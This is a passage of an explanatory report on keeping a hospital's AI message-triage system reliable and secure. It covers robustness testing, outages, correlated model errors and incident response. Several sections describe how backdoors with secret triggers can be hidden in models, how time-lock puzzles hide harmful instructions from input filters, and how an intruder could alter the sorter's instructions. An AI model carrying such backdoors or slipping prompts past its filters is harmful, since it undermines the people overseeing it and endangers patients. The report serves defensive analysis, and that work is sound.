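*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) measured how much the tone of a patient's description affects triage advice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the doctors' reference answers in 91.7 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for clinicians. When the descriptions used a "colorful" tone, its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points, to about 82 per cent. Newer models may cope better, but a hospital that bought GPT-4o because of the 91.7 per cent figure would not have known to expect the drop. *The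 MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or writing style changed.

The firm should therefore test the sorter on altered messages as well as ordinary ones, and report the difference in results. It could use misspelt messages, messages cut off halfway, and messages from a hospital that supplied no training data. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because if 10 of 1,000 messages are emergencies, a sorter that marks everything routine is 99 per cent accurate but misses all ten. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) also measures recall, the share of real emergencies that a model catches, and under-triage, the share of messages it rates as less urgent than they are.

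### Broken inputs and hardware errors

Suppose the portal also accepts readings from patients' home blood pressure monitors. A monitor with a flat battery may send zero or repeat yesterday's reading, and a damaged file may arrive as an empty message. Ordinary software can catch many of these errors before they reach the model by rejecting impossible values, checking the time of each reading, and treating a missing value as missing, not as zero. Engineers test these checks by feeding in damaged files and counting how many get through.

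Hardware faults can also corrupt the model itself. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and a memory fault can flip one. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit changes a weight by less than 1 per cent, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's size, can turn 0.01 into a number with 37 digits. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips. The firm can also recompute the hash of the loaded weights every night and run the model on a fixed set of test messages, so that a damaged copy does not stay in use for weeks.

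### Ratings that become training data

A feedback loop forms when the firm retrains the sorter on the hospital's recent messages and uses the ratings in the records as labels, because the sorter produced most of those ratings. If it marks an unusual description of a stroke as routine and a busy nurse does not correct it, the mistake enters the next training set as a correct example. The new version will probably repeat the mistake, and a test that uses the same records will score it as correct.

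Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* that when successive generations of models are trained on earlier models' output, they lose rare cases first, which in medicine are often the dangerous ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the decline stops if developers add the new output to the original data instead of replacing it. The hospital should therefore keep its old messages, which nurses labelled without the sorter. Nurses can also rate a random 2 per cent of new messages without seeing the sorter's rating, which provides clean labels and measures how far the sorter has drifted.

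### Limits, fallbacks and staged updates

Since no test covers every kind of message, the firm should state the limits within which it tested the sorter, for example messages in English from adults, between 5 and 500 words long. The surrounding software can send anything else to a nurse. The hospital tracks the share of messages outside the limits and the error rate inside them. A sudden rise in that share is an early sign that something has changed. But software can check length and language much more easily than it can recognise a medical problem that was missing from the training data.

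Fallback to a person works only if the person has time. If 400 messages arrive each day and a nurse can read 40 an hour, an outage creates ten hours of nursing work a day. A hospital that cut those hours after buying the message sorter may not have enough staff to take over. A hospital can test its fallback by switching the sorter off for an afternoon and measuring how long urgent messages wait. During an outage, a simpler system can help by putting messages with certain words first and the rest in order of arrival. Order of arrival also prevents a problem that *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* warns about, in which new messages keep a less urgent one at the bottom of the inbox. Some health systems require an answer within 72 hours, however minor the matter.

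Nurses also need to see the original messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* found that summaries written by a model changed clinicians' decisions. A nurse who reads only the summary can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

Updates need a trial period and a way to return to the old version. The firm can first send a new version 5 per cent of the messages and keep the old one ready to take over. The length of the trial depends on the errors it is meant to find. If *n* messages pass without a serious error, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that serious errors are rarer than one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 messages, or 150 days at 20 messages a day. If the new version instead rates every message in the background while the old one still orders the queue, the trial takes about eight days, though nurses have to check 3,000 ratings. The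 firm should also practise switching back to the old version and time how long it takes.

### Too many requests

A service slows down long before it reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals and handling times, the average time from arrival to answer is

T = s / (1 − u)

Here *s* is the average handling time and *u* is the share of the time that the server is busy. If the sorter needs 2 seconds per message, patients' messages take 4 seconds on average when the sorter is busy half the time, 20 seconds at 90 per cent and 200 seconds at 99 per cent. If messages arrive faster than the sorter can handle them, the queue keeps growing. Engineers measure spare capacity with a load test, which raises the number of requests until answers arrive too late. They should repeat the test with one server switched off.

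On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world for about a day because of a bug in a July update to Microsoft's network gateway servers. *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the company had released the update in stages over several weeks, and that it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had also run load tests before the outage, but on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the bug was worse on newer machines with more cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

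On the day of the outage, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so the same traffic gave each remaining server about 16 per cent more work. A fault in Teams had also moved its traffic to the same gateway, and then American traffic reached its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as normally harmless, but it set off the bug. Servers stalled, and the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which stalled in turn. This rerouting normally keeps the service running, but here it spread the failure. In under two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive, and each remaining server had at least five times its usual share of traffic.

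Recovery was slow because waiting requests overwhelmed the servers as soon as they restarted. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so its engineers had to write a new update. The incident is a reason to run the message sorter's load tests on production machines and to let a backlog in gradually. It also shows why a staged release can miss a bug that appears only under rare conditions.

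### Three components and a vote

Engineers often add redundancy, meaning extra components that can take over or outvote one that fails. Suppose three components each give a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, independently, and the system follows the majority. The system is wrong when exactly two components fail or all three do. With *p* = 0.01, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

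If three components each give a wrong result 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, a 34-fold improvement. This calculation works well for three disks that wear out separately. But three identical copies of one model, given the same message and settings, make the same mistakes, so their vote is still wrong 1 per cent of the time. The copies only protect against one of the machines breaking down.

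Different models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models fail together. If both have error rate *p*, it simplifies to

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation *ρ* is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Gorbett and colleagues measured about 0.25 for the written answers of 15 models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured 0.39 for nine models from seven families. The table applies these figures to models that each fail 1 per cent of the time. The models in both studies failed much more often, so the table's results are only illustrations.

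| Correlation of errors | A given pair both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 0.26% to 0.77% |
| 0.39 | 0.40% | 0.40% to 1.19% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

The middle rows give ranges because pairwise correlation does not determine how often all three models fail at once, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The lower figure applies if the third model fails whenever the other two do. At the upper end, a vote can be worse than a single model.

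Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Kohli estimated that the nine votes gave about as much information as two independent ones. People often disagree about these questions too, so clearer tasks may give better results.

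Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, so no vote among the models could have produced the right answer. None of 130 multiple-choice science questions was missed by every model, but this is only limited reassurance, because with a few options and dozens of models, at least one will often be right by luck.

Buying models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also read models' judgements from their internal activity, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. A more accurate second model is usually a better choice than one from a different family. The hospital gains more from a check that works differently,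 such as the fixed rule on chest pain or a nurse who reads the message before seeing the rating. It should not skip the nurse just because two models agree. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* found that the reliability of agreement depends on which rating the models agree on.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Making a model resist deliberate manipulation can make it worse on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for a simple artificial task. Each input contains one strong clue, which points to the right answer with probability *p*, and many weak clues. Each weak clue is almost pure noise, but their average is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can shift every number slightly, which is enough to reverse the weak clues but not the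 strong one. If a model's ordinary error is δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.95, a model with 1 per cent error on ordinary inputs is right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack. This happens because an attacked input whose strong clue is right looks exactly like an ordinary input of the opposite class whose strong clue is wrong. A highly accurate model must rely on the weak clues in the ordinary case, so they lead it to the wrong answer in the attacked case, which is 19 times as common.

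*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures of different classes in standard image collections are much further apart than the alterations researchers usually test, so a model for such data can in principle be both accurate and robust. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to training methods. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that too little data can cause the loss even when a perfect model exists. Adding unlabelled examples, with labels supplied by an ordinary model, reduced errors on both unaltered and altered inputs compared with adversarial training alone.

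The developer can therefore avoid the trade-off if the allowed alterations cannot turn one class into another and it has enough data and a suitable training method. Patient messages meet the first condition less well than photographs do, because a one-word edit can reverse their meaning. The firm should measure ordinary and robust error for each version, and the hospital should see both measurements before choosing a version.

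### When a security repair stops the service

Security repairs can also reduce availability. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication went offline. The NSA attributed the problem to "scheduled routine maintenance". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a more specific explanation from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said that organisations were patching flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, after an alert in October, and that some systems did not come back up as expected. AI had helped find the flaws.

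Other outages that month had different causes. Software bugs disrupted Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Apple blamed an internal update for its outage. A network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration on 13 November grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused the failure (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). Officials found no evidence that an attack had caused the outages or that they were linked. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "completely unrelated", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

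Even unrelated failures can occur under the same pressure to patch quickly. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by Toropin and Tucker (2026) in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*, said that AI finds flaws so quickly that organisations feel they must patch them immediately, often all at once. That leaves little time for the staged updates that would catch a bad patch. Redundancy does not remove the risk either. The NSA said its infrastructure had multiple layers of redundancy, but its internal network still went down, although its most critical functions kept running.

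The hospital faces the same pressure when its supplier announces an urgent patch, but patching every server at once could stop the sorter on a Monday morning. If the firm runs two servers and either can carry the full load, it can patch one, restart it, run the test messages through it, and patch the other an hour later. If the firm runs only one server, the hospital can schedule the patch for a quiet evening and have a nurse read the queue until the sorter is back.

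## Why no requirement can guarantee prevention

The firm behind the message sorter can patch promptly, test every update and keep a spare server, and someone may still break in. Four separate arguments explain why, based on the limits of computation, the statistics of testing, the number of ways into a system, and the chance that an assumption everyone relied on is false. Only the arguments from computation are proofs of impossibility, and people often claim that they prove more than they do.

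### The program that contradicts its detector

The oldest of these proofs is about computer viruses. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He asked whether a detector, D, could read any program and correctly decide whether it is a virus. Suppose D exists.

1. An attacker writes a program, CV, that contains a copy of D.
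2. When CV starts, it runs D on CV's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. CV is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs. CV is then a virus, so D was wrong again.

D could also run forever without answering, which is no more useful than a wrong answer. So no detector can always answer and always be right. Improving D doesn't help, because the attacker can copy the improved version. Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't help either, because legitimate programs can act as viruses. By Cohen's definition, a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) does so whenever it compiles a new version of itself.

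The proof assumes that D must judge every possible program, that it may never make a mistake, and that the attacker's program can run D. Without those conditions, detection can still be useful. Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. His sample virus marked infected files with the number 1234567, so a scanner could look for that number until the attacker changed it to 123456. He also suggested accepting some false positives and false negatives, and watching for events that are rare in normal use. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise concludes that the impossibility result doesn't make detection hopeless.

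The hospital can also let its server run only programs on an approved list. Nobody then has to decide whether an unknown program is a virus, because the server won't run it. However, staff can't install what they like, and a program on the list may still turn out to be harmful, as LiteLLM did.

Cohen's proof is about programs in general, and models are more limited. A sorter that accepts messages of limited length can receive only a finite number of different messages, so in principle someone could test them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens, too many to test in practice. The obstacle for models is therefore time, and the relevant proofs come from cryptography.

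### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets him get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate.

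One backdoor construction works on any classifier. The contractor adds a check for a digital signature, and the model behaves exactly as before unless the small details of an application contain a valid signature. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find any case where the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who has collected several doctored applications cannot produce a new one. This guarantee does not cover testers who can look inside the model.

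A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The contractor runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, so it does not show that a contractor can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

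Goldwasser and colleagues consider three remedies that don't require finding the backdoor:

- The contractor could prove that he ran the agreed training method correctly, with random numbers he did not choose. This takes considerably more computation than honest training. It also doesn't suit a bank that is paying for expertise, because then there is no agreed method to check.
- The bank could train the model a little further. The signature backdoor can survive this.
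- The bank could add random noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the bank knows how large the contractor's alterations are. A contractor who knows about the noise can make larger ones.

Kaneko (2026) narrows the threat in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proving that an attacker cannot get this kind of secrecy if the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs a trigger condition from labelled examples has in effect learned the condition, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the attacker and the defender could learn a condition that depended on one secret position. Neither did better than chance when the condition rested on a hard cryptographic problem.

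The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and may get them only after an incident. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the random numbers. For the firm, the risk of a provably hidden backdoor comes mainly from whoever trained its base model. A stranger who posts on web pages can still do damage, as the 250-document experiment showed, but probably can't get a cryptographic guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden.

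### Prompts that a filter cannot read

Many developers try to block harmful requests with a filter that uses less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that anyone can make the puzzle quickly but opening it takes a long calculation. In the standard version, each step of the calculation needs the result of the one before, so adding computers does not speed it up.

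The attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in a prompt that reads like an ordinary one. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary a great deal, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic because a filter as capable as the model would cost about as much to run, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

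Output filters face a similar limit. Ball and colleagues show that for every model, there could be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In these cases, the harm lies in an answer's consequences, which the filter cannot look up. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded.

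Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, because developers do not normally train a model to solve hidden puzzles and obey the instructions inside. They argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, and they cite a flaw in Ethereum, a blockchain platform, that once seemed artificial and let thieves steal more than $60 million in 2016. The warning is reasonable, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

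The proofs concern filters that run outside a model and cannot see its weights. They do not rule out training the model to refuse, monitoring its internal activity, or limiting what the surrounding system can do. In the hospital's case, even if a hidden instruction gets past every filter, the model's only visible answers are "urgent", "soon" and "routine".

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

If nobody can inspect a model for every flaw, the firm can at least test it on a large number of messages. Suppose it runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

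(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule sets how long to try out an update. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, a billion uses would still produce 300,000 failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
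|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A hospital that receives 400 messages a day handles 146,000 a year, so the same 10,000 tests are consistent with up to 44 failures a year, though the true number could be zero. To promise less than one failure a year, the firm would need about 440,000 clean tests, each with a rating that a nurse has confirmed.

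Even this modest bound depends on the test messages being a random sample of the ones the sorter will receive, and an attacker doesn't send a random sample. A backdoor might be triggered by an odd phrase that occurs by chance in one message in 10 million. The chance that 10,000 random tests include it is about one in a thousand. The firm finds no errors in its tests and states a bound of 0.03 per cent, which is correct for ordinary patients. But the attacker can put the phrase in every message he sends, and the sorter will get all of them wrong.

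Hiring people to attack the model is better than random testing because they look for bad inputs on purpose. But their attempts are not a random sample, so 3/*n* does not apply. If 500 attackers fail, the firm has learned something about those attackers and their methods, but it still has no figure for the chance that the next attacker, who may also try many times, will succeed.

### Thirty-eight routes

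The third argument needs no clever attacker, only a determined one. RAND's study of weight theft lists 38 routes to the weights. Suppose a developer closes each of them with 99 per cent reliability, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all 38 hold is

0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

There is about a one in three chance that at least one route is open, even though every control on the list looks excellent. To have a 99 per cent chance that every route is closed, the developer would need controls that are about 99.97 per cent reliable on each route.

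Nobody has measured the 99 per cent figure for each route, and the assumption that routes fail independently is only illustrative. In a real company, one stolen administrator account may open ten routes at once. The chance that all 38 routes hold would be 99 per cent if the failures always coincided and 62 per cent if no two ever did. The illustration's result is near the pessimistic end of that range.

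The same multiplication can also help the defender. If a thief has to get past two independent controls on every route, each 99 per cent reliable, the controls on any one route will stop the thief 99.99 per cent of the time, and there is a 99.6 per cent chance that all 38 routes hold. This is the argument for RAND's independent layers of defence, though a developer can't rule out that two controls share an undiscovered flaw.

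### Flaws that nobody has found or fixed

No one can count unknown flaws, but the number people find each year gives some idea of how many already existed. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. Many of these flaws must already have been present in systems in use in 2025, even where the owners had patched everything they knew about.

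Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4 per cent, which would be roughly 1,400 flaws. According to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026), Google's researchers counted far fewer, with 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the two evidently define exploitation differently. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that the software's maker has already published and patched, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. If so, releasing a patch also increases the risk to everyone who has not yet installed it.

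Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its restricted Mythos model to search important software for flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 37,966 |
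| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that Glasswing overloads the people who maintain free software, often without getting much fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of this criticism but points out that the public list covers only open-source projects, so a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs in its own products doesn't appear there.

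It is fairer to compare the 217 fixes with the 5,087 disclosed flaws, of which they make up 4 per cent, than with the 37,966 findings, most of which a model flagged and no one has checked. By the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches, or 12 per cent. The 18,000 in that headline are problems in Anthropic's own systems, which the company can fix without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

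Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic discloses a flaw, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The shorter period should speed up repairs, but a hospital can't install a patch until it exists. Verizon's median time for a complete fix was 43 days for flaws that attackers were already using, which suggests that many organisations will still be exposed when Anthropic publishes the details.

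### When the mathematics behind encryption weakens

A developer can close every route of attack it knows about and still depend on something outside its control. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and believed to be extremely hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many people have tried to solve them and failed.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had independently led each company to flaws in some encryption methods used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics of those methods, so they were there from the start. The companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards are encryption methods meant to withstand a future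 quantum computer, and they rely on different mathematics.

The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and on 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists and saw no immediate threat.

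It is unclear how serious the discovery is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards or said whether the discovery weakens them or breaks them completely. Prince's advice is therefore a precaution and not evidence that RSA is broken. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat is hard to check because they are withholding their methods. However, they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the start of 2031 as the American and British authorities' goal for the same change.

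A separate discovery shows why switching once may not be enough. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on certain structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote both the backdoor proof and the filter proof, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer with astronomical resources and does not improve on known attacks with ordinary computers. She argues that confidence in encryption should come from serious attempts to break it that fail, and she welcomes AI as a new way to make those attempts. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

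Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the real measure of readiness as agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another. The firm therefore needs to know where its products use encryption and be able to change the method without rewriting them. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and the hospital can do little about messages it has already sent. Unlike a stolen model, which may be obsolete in three years, a message about an HIV diagnosis will still be private in thirty.

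Unlike Cohen's proof about viruses, the proofs about hidden backdoors and filters assume that certain problems can't be solved quickly. If someone found a fast way to solve the problems behind Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden backdoors, the proof that no efficient test can find them would fail.

### What a proof can guarantee

Some components come with proofs, which is a strong argument that security isn't only a matter of luck and effort. Cohen showed that no program can judge every other program correctly, but a developer only has to write one program and can write it so that a proof is possible.

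In formal verification, an engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must always or never do. Someone then writes a proof that the code meets it, in a language that lets a small program check each step. The limit of 3/*n* does not apply, because the proof covers every input that the specification allows, including the ones an attacker would choose, rather than only the 10,000 that a test might try.

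Machine-checked proofs used to require too much labor. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, had taken an Australian team roughly 20 person-years by 2009. AI has greatly reduced that labor, because models can now write the long, tedious steps. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote them, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

The firm could use this to prove things about the software around its sorter, such as that the queue accepts only the three permitted ratings whatever text the model produces, or that a message containing "chest pain" always goes to a nurse. No prompt injection can overturn these guarantees. But the firm cannot prove in the same way that the model recognises a heart attack, because nobody can write down exactly which messages describe one.

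The guarantee also stops at the edge of the specification. Three things commonly lie outside it:

- **Hardware.** The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. A memory fault can change a proven program while it runs, and an attacker may learn secrets from its timing or power use, which most specifications do not mention.
- **People.** A receptionist can paste a message into a chatbot, and an administrator can install an older version that nobody has proved anything about.
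- **A wrong specification.** In 2017, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke WPA2, the standard protection for wireless networks, although others had proved its key exchange secure. The proof was correct. It showed that the key stays secret, and the attack never revealed the key. It tricked devices into installing the same key twice, which the proof had not considered.

As proofs become easier to produce, checking the specification matters more. Even if a model writes both the specification and the proof, a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it meets a hospital's needs. Software can be proven to follow a rule about chest pain and still miss a patient who describes the pain as an elephant sitting on him.

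Suppose proofs closed all four software-flaw routes on RAND's list of attacks, and the defence against each of the other 34 still had a 99 per cent chance of holding. The chance that every defence holds would rise from 68 to 71 per cent. The real benefit would probably be larger, because attackers use software flaws more than most other routes, but they could still bribe an engineer.

### Why this does not excuse weak protection

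Experts agree that nobody can prevent every attack, and these arguments show that some attack will remain possible. But ordinary protection still reduces how many attacks succeed and how much damage each one does, so these arguments alone do not excuse a company that has lost its customers' data.

In the calculation with 38 routes, a developer whose defences are each 99 per cent reliable has a 68 per cent chance that all of them hold. At 90 per cent reliability, the chance is less than 2 per cent. Neither developer can guarantee that its weights are safe, but the second has almost certainly left at least one route open. Attackers also have limited budgets, so one with only $10,000 cannot use a route that costs $1 million to open.

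Most of the weaknesses in the 2026 figures do not involve undecidable problems or undetectable backdoors. Google found that attackers were mostly getting better at exploiting flaws for which a patch already existed. Cohen's proof does not excuse a firm that leaves such a flaw open for six months, because someone had already found the flaw and published a fix. Similarly, the legal standard of care depends on whether the measures suited the risk, not on whether they worked.

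The arguments affect what the hospital should put in its contract. Neither side can check a promise from the firm that its model contains no backdoor, so the hospital is better off with a promise to install urgent patches within two weeks, and with the right to see the records.

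## Detecting attacks, responding to them and checking from outside

The right to see the firm's records is of little use if nobody kept any. Record-keeping is the first of several duties that matter once prevention has failed. Someone also has to detect the attack, decide whether to stop the system, restore it safely, tell the people harmed and fix the cause.

### From the log to the correction

Suppose an intruder changes one sentence in the message sorter's standing instructions so that the sorter rates messages about a certain drug as routine, and nobody notices for three weeks.

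A log is an automatic record of who did what and when. For the sorter, each entry should hold the time, the account, the version of the model, a hash of the standing instructions and the rating. The hash lets the firm find the minute when the instructions changed and list every message the sorter has rated since. The firm doesn't need to log the text of the messages, and doing so would create a second store of confidential medical information. An intruder may try to edit the log, so the firm should keep it on a separate machine, where the sorter's servers can add entries but not change them. The AI Act's six-month minimum for the hospital's logs may be too short, since the most capable intruders often stay hidden for years.

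An alert has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. At two in the morning, the person who receives it is probably a junior engineer, who will hesitate to switch off a hospital's queue. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, but this is little use if they are afraid to do so. The firm and the hospital should agree in advance who may stop the sorter without asking anyone, and promise not to punish that person for stopping it needlessly.

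To recover, the firm needs a copy of the system from before the intrusion. If the intruder got in on 1 March and the firm notices on 22 March, a backup from 15 March contains the altered sentence. The firm also has to replace every password and key the intruder could have read. Meanwhile, nurses should reread the messages that the sorter may have underrated, and the hospital should contact the patients who waited too long. The firm also has to block the route the intruder used and keep the three weeks of wrong ratings out of the next training set.

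### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent sessions. That gives 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of the alerts are real. In general,

share of alerts that are real = da / (da + f(1 − a))

Here *a* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Because *a* is so small, the result depends far more on *f* than on *d*.

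| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

If each alert takes half an hour to check, the provider in the first row needs about 5,000 hours, nearly three years of one person's work.

A second check can help if it looks for different signs. If it keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, 94 true and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half are real. However, discarding the other true alerts means that five more attacks go undetected.

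Counting alerts by account takes less work. If a million innocent accounts hold ten sessions each and false alarms occur at random, about 45 accounts will have two or more false alerts, and probably none will have three. An account with three alerts therefore deserves immediate attention. In practice, however, false alarms also cluster by account. For example, a security teacher who regularly discusses attacks may set off the detector every day.

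The hospital has an easier problem because it handles only 400 messages a day. The same detector would raise a false alarm there about three times a week, and a nurse could check each one in a minute. Most of the hospital's alerts would still be false, but this matters much less with so few of them.

### The alert of 27 June

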